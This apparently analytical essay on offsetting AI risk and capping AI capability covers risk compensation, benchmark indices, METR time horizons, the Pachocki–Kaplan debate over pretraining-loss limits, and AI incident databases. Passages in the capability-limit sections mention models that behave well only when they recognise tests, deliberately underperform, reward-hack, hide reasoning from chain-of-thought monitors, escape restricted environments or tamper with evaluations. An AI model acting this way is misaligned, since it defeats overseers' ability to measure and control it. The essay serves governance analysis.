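Some critics thought that no donation could be large enough. One asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder, and another said that nobody can offset the creation of something that ends the world. The comparison with murder is imperfect. Saving a stranger's life doesn't offset a murder, because it does nothing for the victim, but an employee who adds one in a million to the chance of extinction can offset that by removing one in a million elsewhere, which leaves everyone's risk unchanged. However, the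 employee has to estimate both numbers correctly, and if the catastrophe happens, no later donation can correct the mistake.

Another criticism is that the donation may fail for the same reason as the job, even if the employee's arithmetic is reasonable. For example, someone might join an AI company because they believe that technical research inside careful companies will make AI safe, then donate to organisations that pursue the same kind of research. If the belief is wrong, both the job and the donation fail. A good offset would work like insurance, doing the most good if the employee's own strategy fails. This person might instead fund a campaign for stricter regulation. The criticism is hard to answer because people naturally donate to causes that fit their existing beliefs.

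Donations also do little to protect an employee's judgement. A person who gives a large salary to causes they admire has a good reason to keep earning it and to do what the company asks. One participant suggested giving almost everything above $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity, since this removes most of the temptation. This would not offset the harm, but it might make the employee more willing to refuse harmful work. Another participant objected that "safety causes" is such a broad label that some of the money could speed up AI capabilities.

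### Gains that would have happened anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, because a model that misbehaves brings lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. In a simple economic analysis, a company pays for safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than one spent on capability. Safety work up to that point would have happened anyway, so the company can't count it as an offset. If a charity pays for similar work, the company can move its own safety money to capability. A charity adds more when it funds work with little commercial value, such as methods for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty.

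Changes in public attention can also cancel safety gains. Companies and governments put more effort into safety when they are alarmed by visible accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Preventing small accidents removes some of that alarm, and the effort may fall again. This adjustment is slow and uneven, so it is unlikely to cancel the gains exactly. Still, if small accidents persuade governments to act, preventing them could leave the world less prepared for a large one.

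Voluntary safeguards can also shift danger from one company to another, just as protecting one forest can lead farmers to clear another. If only cautious companies adopt the safeguards and slow down as a result, less careful competitors may take the lead. Some of the danger that a cautious company reports removing would then have only moved to its competitors.

Some companies make a stronger claim, that capability progress makes safety research possible. In 2023 Anthropic said that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If this is right, some safety gains depend on capability progress, and a developer could reasonably count those as partial compensation, but not gains that researchers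 could have made with weaker models.

One researcher tested the claim in 2026 on 521 papers and blog posts about AI safety, published between 2019 and 2025 and taken from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each work's dependence on frontier models from 1, where the central result needed no AI model at all, to 4, where it needed a frontier model. It could rate 477 of the works:

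| Rating | Dependence on frontier models | All rated works | Most cited quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No model needed, or weaker models sufficient | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped but were not necessary | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | Frontier model necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Scores varied by field. None of the 43 theoretical works scored above 2, while most work on testing models scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%. This makes sense because methods for restraining dangerous models are hard to test on models too weak to be dangerous.

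The ratings are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and agreed with five, though the other five were off by only one level and none involved a 4. The finding that few works need a frontier model seems more robust, since only 5% of a sample of 100 received a 4 even under a scoring guide written to favour the companies' claim. But the data exclude the companies' unpublished research, which probably depends most on frontier models.

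A low rating also doesn't mean that capability progress was irrelevant. Today's weaker models were once at the frontier, and much of the safety research in 2025 used systems that nobody had in 2020. The share of works rated 1 or 2 fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to 61% in 2023, after capable chatbots arrived, and has barely changed since. The study therefore suggests that a pause of a year or two would leave most safety researchers with plenty to do. It is much weaker evidence about a permanent freeze, and it can't show what researchers would have discovered if capability had stopped improving.

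### When safety work increases capability

Safety research can also add to the danger it is meant to offset. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly as a safety method, but it also made chatbots far more useful, and critics blame it for speeding up competition between companies.

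In the debate after ChatGPT's release, one participant argued that such side effects are usually small. This participant estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capability, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more people to capability research might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and computing power is a bottleneck. With a 1% speed-up, something that would have taken ten years arrives about five weeks sooner. If the estimate is right, almost any useful safety research justifies that speed-up. But the estimate is a rough guess, and a few discoveries could have large effects even if the average effect is small.

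Another participant wanted safety researchers to choose topics that don't increase general capability, such as making image-recognition systems harder to fool, which tends to reduce their accuracy on ordinary images. Others replied that unreliability keeps companies from selling AI for many purposes, so any real improvement in reliability makes AI more valuable and attracts investment. The disagreement is partly about what "capability" means, since a more reliable product can be worth more without being able to do anything new.

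People can also respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, an indirect effect called *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Many later studies found little or no such effect, but the evidence is stronger for racing drivers, who can win by going slightly faster.

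A simple model explains how risk compensation could cancel the benefits of AI safety research. Other people's safety research has reached a level $S$, and a developer chooses a level of capability $C$. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is:

$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

This chance falls as capability rises and increases with safety research. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of $C + k$, where $k$ is the value of life without AI. A catastrophe is worth zero. The developer therefore chooses $C$ to maximise:

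$$(C + k)\,e^{-C/S}$$

If $S$ is greater than $k$, the best choice is $C = S - k$, so each additional unit of safety research leads to one additional unit of capability. Otherwise, the best choice is to build nothing. The table shows the result when $k$ is 10. The last column assumes that capability can't go above 30.

| Safety research | Capability chosen with no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance with capability limited to 30 |
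|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 47% |
| 80 | 70 | 42% | 69% |
| 160 | 150 | 39% | 83% |

If the developer had kept capability at 10, doubling safety research from 20 to 40 would have raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%. Instead, the developer increases capability and the chance falls to 47%. It considers the larger benefits worth the extra risk, so by its own standards it has made no mistake. If it thought life without AI was as bad as a catastrophe, so that $k$ was zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would stay at 37% however much safety research anyone did.

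The result depends on the assumption that more capability always brings more benefit. If the benefit has a limit, safety research eventually helps again, because the developer stops gaining from added capability. Aviation followed a similar path. There were few crashes when flying was too dangerous to be popular, and more as aircraft became safe enough for people to use. Later safety work made each flight much safer, since airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Studies of other technologies also usually find that safety measures help somewhat.

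A critic of applying the model to AI pointed out that risk compensation happens only if developers are holding back because of the danger. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety research can't make them go any faster. The model's author agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but thought this might change. If companies slowed down as Amodei proposes, safety progress would give them a reason to speed up again.

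A gap target would make risk compensation official policy, since every improvement in control would allow an equal increase in capability. Expected harm could still rise, because a failure of control does more damage when the system is more powerful. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require control to improve faster than capability. A freeze avoids the problem completely. A target for expected harm avoids it in principle, but in practice only if the regulator can measure the harm well enough to notice the extra risk.

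### Reversibility

If a habitat offset fails to replace a lost marsh, the regulator can at least demand another offset. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) explains why a mistake with superintelligent AI could be much harder to correct. Such a system might kill or impoverish billions of people quickly, might be very different from its predecessors, and would be hard to alter once deployed or widely distributed. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

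Governments can lift a freeze on capability that turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't undo all the harm it caused. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay. This is a serious objection to a long freeze, but a weaker one to a short delay that makes a catastrophe less likely.

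Conservation regulators use multipliers to allow for failed offsets. These work when the failures are independent, because some of the restored marshes will survive. Safety methods, however, may all fail for the same reason, for example because a model has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test. Ten methods that depend on honest test results would then offer little more protection than one.

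The better precedent is a mitigation bank that restores the land before it sells any credits. For AI, a company would have to demonstrate better control before it trained or released a more capable model, and independent evaluators would have to confirm the improvement. Pachocki's milestones follow this order, and nobody has to decide how much safety is worth one unit of capability. But the milestones still require a measure of capability reliable enough to determine when a company has reached a limit.

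## Measuring AI capability with one number and setting limits on it

A limit on capability needs a scale that will still work on models much stronger than today's. Models soon approach the maximum score on ordinary tests, or *benchmarks*, which then can't measure further progress. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-3, the best model in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A limit tied to MMLU in 2020 would have been useful for about three years.

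### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The research group Epoch AI gets around this by placing old and new benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses a method that Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, based on *item response theory*, the mathematics with which examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$. The chance that the model answers a question correctly depends on the difference between them:

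$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

If a model's ability $C$ equals a benchmark's difficulty $D$, the model gets half the questions right. The number $a$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Nobody can observe $C$, $D$ or $a$, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the published scores at once.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard one and scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If $a$ is 1, a score of 88% puts the third model 2 units above the easy benchmark, and 27% puts it 1 unit below the hard one. So the hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one. The old model is level with the easy benchmark, and the new model is 1 unit above the hard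 one. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one.

The series can therefore continue after each test stops being useful. Companies can also add private tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, describes how Anthropic built its own version from public and internal benchmarks.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Less than a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In September 2026 Epoch had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

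Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Around then, companies began to build *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and to rely more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for the same change in four metrics and found none in an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Companies may not have used reinforcement learning to train models for those conditions. If so, part of the acceleration reflects which skills companies chose to train.

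The index's margin of error matters for any limit. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Those seven points equal half a year of progress at the recent rate. If a treaty had set a limit of 155, nobody could have established whether Gemini 3 Pro had crossed it.

When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, a few faulty questions can greatly distort its ability estimate, because the formula moves the estimate about 18 times as far for a rise from 98% to 99% as for a rise from 50% to 51%. The units also come from the formula, as they do for IQ. A step from 150 to 160 multiplies a model's odds of success on a given question by the same factor as a step from 160 to 170, but the two steps may not add equal danger. And because the index merges many skills, a model that improved only at hacking would barely raise its score.

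### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to picture. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human professional. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

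$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes, $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is item response theory again, except that a task's difficulty comes from how long it takes humans instead of from other models' scores.

A model with a horizon of 12 hours will fail half of the 12-hour tasks, so someone can't leave it alone with half a day's work and expect it to succeed. If $b$ is 0.6, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. METR therefore publishes horizons for 80% success as well.

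The measured trend depends on which tasks are used. When METR added new tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two unchanged versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5, also unchanged, rose by 55%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A limit set in hours would therefore have corresponded to a different level of capability after METR revised its test.

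METR needed new tasks because models were becoming too capable for the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, researchers need tasks that it often fails. Once it completes nearly every task, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. With horizons doubling every 89 days, that interval spans about eleven months of progress. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when the longest estimate was 12 hours, described that as close to the maximum METR could measure, since longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create enough similar software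 tasks to keep up through the end of 2026.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This is a particular problem for companies' safety policies, because companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities, and so its risks, are below some upper bound. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, which have no answer key to leak and no obvious ceiling. However, nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so it is difficult to turn a list of the problems a model has solved into a consistent scale.

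Some forecasters instead estimate time horizons from the capability index. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that results on real work are very different. In internal company data, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on the index were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

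Benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough for a computer to grade, and METR's human timings come from generally skilled programmers, who can take up to ten times as long as a specialist. A solution that passes a benchmark's checks may also be unusable. METR's *Notes* describe a test of recent AI agents' fixes for software faults. About half of the fixes that passed the automatic checks would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software.

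This criticism is stronger against forecasts than against limits. A limit can use a scale that exaggerates everything by a factor of 30, as long as that factor stays the same. But the same article argues that the gap is widening. If so, a given reading corresponds to less practical ability each year, and a fixed limit becomes stricter than intended.

### Pretraining loss

The common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 would rest on a measure that doesn't involve tasks at all. He made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. *Pretraining loss* is how badly it then predicts text it hasn't seen:

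$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a test has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is 0.77. A perfect predictor would give every token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero.

*Perplexity* is $e^L$, about 2.15 in this example, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Loss and log-perplexity are therefore the same number.

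OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which outsiders haven't seen. Secrecy matters because a model that has memorised the test text will appear to predict well. In a conversation recorded in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff called the codebase their best test text and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually guard such figures closely.

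Pachocki matched the readings with the abilities that appeared at each level:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | The model that began solving open mathematical problems | Results that mathematicians had long sought |
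| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability its models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for a model with a loss of 0.76. It would be about 50% in the window from 0.68 to 0.70. So small differences in loss can accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

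Pachocki argues that loss will stay informative when benchmarks don't. Giving GPT-2 a modern exam would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely mastered the exams of GPT-2's time, but researchers can still measure how well each model predicts text. Using loss also means they don't need to know in advance which dangerous ability to test for. Nobody could have predicted that mathematical breakthroughs would begin near a loss of 0.76, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear at 0.70.

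He is particularly worried about AI's contribution to pretraining research. After mathematicians at OpenAI saw a model resolve one old question after another, he concluded that a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining was conceivable as early as 2027. He expects monitoring to improve too slowly to keep up. A limit on loss would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done.

Pachocki wants the limits to be "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers could pass a limit after reaching a milestone, and his example is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other models read the intermediate reasoning that a model writes down. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

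### Why loss began to fall faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so the cause of the acceleration affects how soon developers would need an agreement.

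On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary causes explain most of the line's steepness. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply all those improvements together, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the steep line reflects catching up and should flatten.

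OpenAI gives a fairly similar explanation. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The test text is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. There have been too few models since February to tell so far whether this is a lasting change of pace or a single jump.

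### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft was the first to publish a figure comparable to OpenAI's. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is valid because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and both companies use the same *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens.

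Most companies use different tokenizers, so their models' losses per token can't be compared. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text, a byte being roughly one letter. Model A's tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens, and its loss is 0.80 per token. Model B's tokenizer divides it into 200 longer tokens, and its loss is 0.95 per token. Model B predicted the text better, with a total loss of 200 × 0.95 = 190, compared with 250 × 0.80 = 200 for model A. Model B's loss per token is higher only because each of its tokens contains more text to predict.

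The remedy is to divide by the length of the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Suleyman suggested *bits per byte*:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens} \times \text{loss per token}}{\text{bytes} \times \ln 2}$$

Model A scores 0.289 and model B scores 0.274, so the order is now correct. The same correction could show whether OpenAI's tokenizer change distorted its series. If GPT-4o's tokens are longer, its loss per token understates how much it improved on GPT-4.

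Measuring bits per byte still requires choosing a text. A model trained on a lot of program code will do well on OpenAI's codebase even if it is poor at everything else, and Pachocki acknowledges that code is a bad test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they were trained on little of it. Companies would also need a shared text that stayed out of all their training data. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test, but companies would then have to give that body access to unreleased models.

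Deciding where to place a limit is also difficult because nobody knows how low loss can go. It can't reach zero, since some of any text is unpredictable. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. Then the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 59% of the avoidable loss, and a further fall to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remainder. If the floor is 0.30, the first fall removed 33% and the next would remove 13% of the remainder. Pachocki expects that near the floor, small improvements in loss will mean large leaps in intelligence, which would require setting limits closer and closer together.

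### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using loss to set limits is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems, write software and behave as assistants.

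His comparison of OpenAI's models shows the problem. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

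Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses such gains, and he has seen their importance first-hand. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models. He regards reinforcement learning as drawing out abilities created in pretraining. If that is right, a limit on loss also limits the abilities that reinforcement learning can draw out. Kaplan's figures don't refute this, but they show that the limit is loose, since developers can make a system much more capable without improving the pretrained model.

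The figures also come from a period that was unfavourable to loss as a measure of capability. OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so nearly all of its models' progress had to come from elsewhere. Loss has fallen quickly since, and it may have tracked capability better in 2026. That may not continue under a limit on loss, though, because developers would have a reason to seek their gains outside pretraining again.

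Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit could lead developers who can't improve pretraining to do more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so if the reward is flawed, the model can learn to maximise the score or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's recent models with more pretraining also misbehaved less often in automated tests, although Kaplan cautions that they were better at recognising tests. A limit could therefore lead to agents that are built on weaker base models, trained more heavily with reinforcement learning, and less trustworthy.

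Pachocki also has a point here, because his milestones address a danger that comes from pretraining itself. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contained when asked to. Kaplan hopes that developers can respond by making monitor models stronger in proportion. These could still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted computer environment or tampering with an evaluation.

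A pause in pretraining might also achieve less than it seems to. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's reply, notes that companies could spend the time finding better training methods. When the limit rose, they would apply all the improvements at once, and loss might drop sharply, as gw thinks it did at OpenAI in March 2026. The delay would still give people time to improve monitoring, but the next model would be a larger step beyond the models they had tested that monitoring on.

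### Goodhart's law

Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate loss once it mattered to them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, when central banks were trying to control inflation using money supply statistics that had previously been good predictors.

Pachocki's defence is that many research teams have spent years trying to lower perplexity, and lower perplexity has consistently brought more intelligent models. This is good evidence that loss remains a useful measure when developers are trying to lower it. Under a limit, however, a developer who wants to continue would prefer a high reading. Memorising the test, the traditional way to cheat, would lower the reading. The developer might instead choose a test text unlike its model's training data, or take the measurement before the last part of pretraining. It could also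 move some of the learning into a later stage and give that stage another name. Pachocki observes that new methods can blur the line between the stages.

Benchmark indices can overstate or understate a model's ability. A company that wants customers has a reason to train its models on questions like those in the tests, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. A company approaching a limit has a reason to test its model badly, for example by allowing few attempts or withholding tools. Models may also underperform on purpose. A regulator needs both secret questions, to reduce overstatement, and independent testers who try hard to get the best performance, to reduce understatement.

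The measure governments have used most is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds trigger duties such as testing and reporting rather than bans, but a treaty could use the same measure to set a limit.

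Compute is harder to misreport than loss or benchmark scores because large training runs need warehouses of chips and a lot of electricity. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins. Its weakness as a measure is that the same amount of compute yields more capability every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate held, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after that, which is below both thresholds.

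The effect is already visible. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developers didn't do this to avoid regulation, since they want cheaper training anyway, but a binding limit would give them another reason to train efficiently.

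One response is to limit all the computing a company does to improve its models, including experiments and reinforcement learning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies can't evade by relabelling their work. Counting all of a company's work as capabilities work would be the simplest rule, but it would leave no computing power for safety research or for serving outside users. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases, count the work as capabilities, because a wrongly exempted project does more damage than a wrongly restricted one. They also ignore work that uses very little computing power. This keeps the rule practical, but a clever idea that takes little computing power to test could still speed up everything a company does with its remaining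 allowance.

### What each limit would stop

The three measures become available at different times, and those that come earlier are less closely related to what a model can do.

| Limit on | When a developer knows the reading | Would stop | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Ever larger training runs | Better algorithms that use the same computing power |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Stronger base models, whether they come from more computing power or better algorithms | Gains from reinforcement learning, as between GPT-4o and o3 |
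| Capability index | After training | The release of models that perform better on the tested tasks, whatever the method | The creation of the model, or gains in abilities that no benchmark covers |

The timing matters most if a company is allowed to use a model internally before anyone tests it. A capability limit on releases would not stop the company from using an unreleased model to develop its successor. Kaplan would add a waiting period before developers use a new frontier model this way. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up research. Lorica would give monitoring and AI's share of development work at least as much attention as any measure of performance.

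Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than they appear to, because Pachocki asked for limits on perplexity together with other measurements. His proposal therefore withstands the objection that loss alone is inadequate, but the other measurements have to include capability after reinforcement learning. For example, an agreement could require developers to stop at a loss of 0.89 or a capability score of 145, whichever came first. GPT-4.5 would have reached the loss limit and o3 the capability limit, while GPT-4o and o1 would have stayed within both.

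With a double limit, a developer gains less by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because it will eventually reach the limit on the capability score. It can still shift effort up to that point, so Kaplan's worry about badly designed rewards remains. The double limit also makes unnecessary delays more likely, since an error in either reading can halt work on a harmless model. Developers could reduce these delays by inspecting a model more closely when it reaches the loss limit and stopping only when it reaches the capability limit. But they would then lose the main advantage of using loss, which is that a developer can stop before the more capable model exists.

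## Counting the gross harms of AI

Capability measures describe what AI systems could do. Researchers track what the systems have already done to people by counting *incidents*, events in which AI contributed to harm.

The most widely quoted yearly incident counts appear in the AI Index, a survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), which argues for outside testing of AI, gives 149 for 2023. The count had stayed below 100 until 2022, and it rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

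These are gross figures, since nobody has subtracted the harm that AI prevented. They also count only records in the AI Incident Database, so their meaning depends on what its editors accept.

### Who records an incident

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Members of the public send in news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors decide which describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't investigate whether the allegation is true.

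The definition includes near misses, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The editors record an incident if a factory robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A chatbot's false answer counts only once someone relies on it, such as a lawyer who files it in court. Dangers that haven't yet led to an event, such as a newly discovered way to attack a model, go into a separate list of *issues*.

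The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in the news instead of relying on submissions. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events, and language models sort the events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models classify each event from a summary first and then from the individual articles. If the articles get different labels, the event gets the most common one. An incident must involve actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The robot that the worker switched off would therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

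AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent archive with a wider scope. It covers ordinary algorithms and automated systems as well as AI, and public controversies as well as harmful events.

The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses records from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own, then sorts them by type of risk and rates their severity. If both sources show the same trend, one doesn't independently confirm the other.

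| Database | Who finds the events | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public submits documents and editors review them | Alleged harm and near harm, with other dangers listed separately as issues |
| OECD monitor | Software searches the news | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible harm (hazards), labelled separately |
| AIAAIC | Contributors and editors | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
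| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Nobody, since it reuses the AI Incident Database | The same incidents, with added ratings |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no generally accepted definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses.

### When several reports are one incident

One event can produce dozens of articles, so each database needs a rule for deciding when two articles describe the same event. Editors of the AI Incident Database attach later reports to the existing record, even if those reports add victims or announce a lawsuit. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation, reports of both belong to one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported over 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports, or about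 four per incident.

The OECD's software compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether any of them match. But the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death that leads to a lawsuit six months later and a verdict after two years could therefore count as three events.

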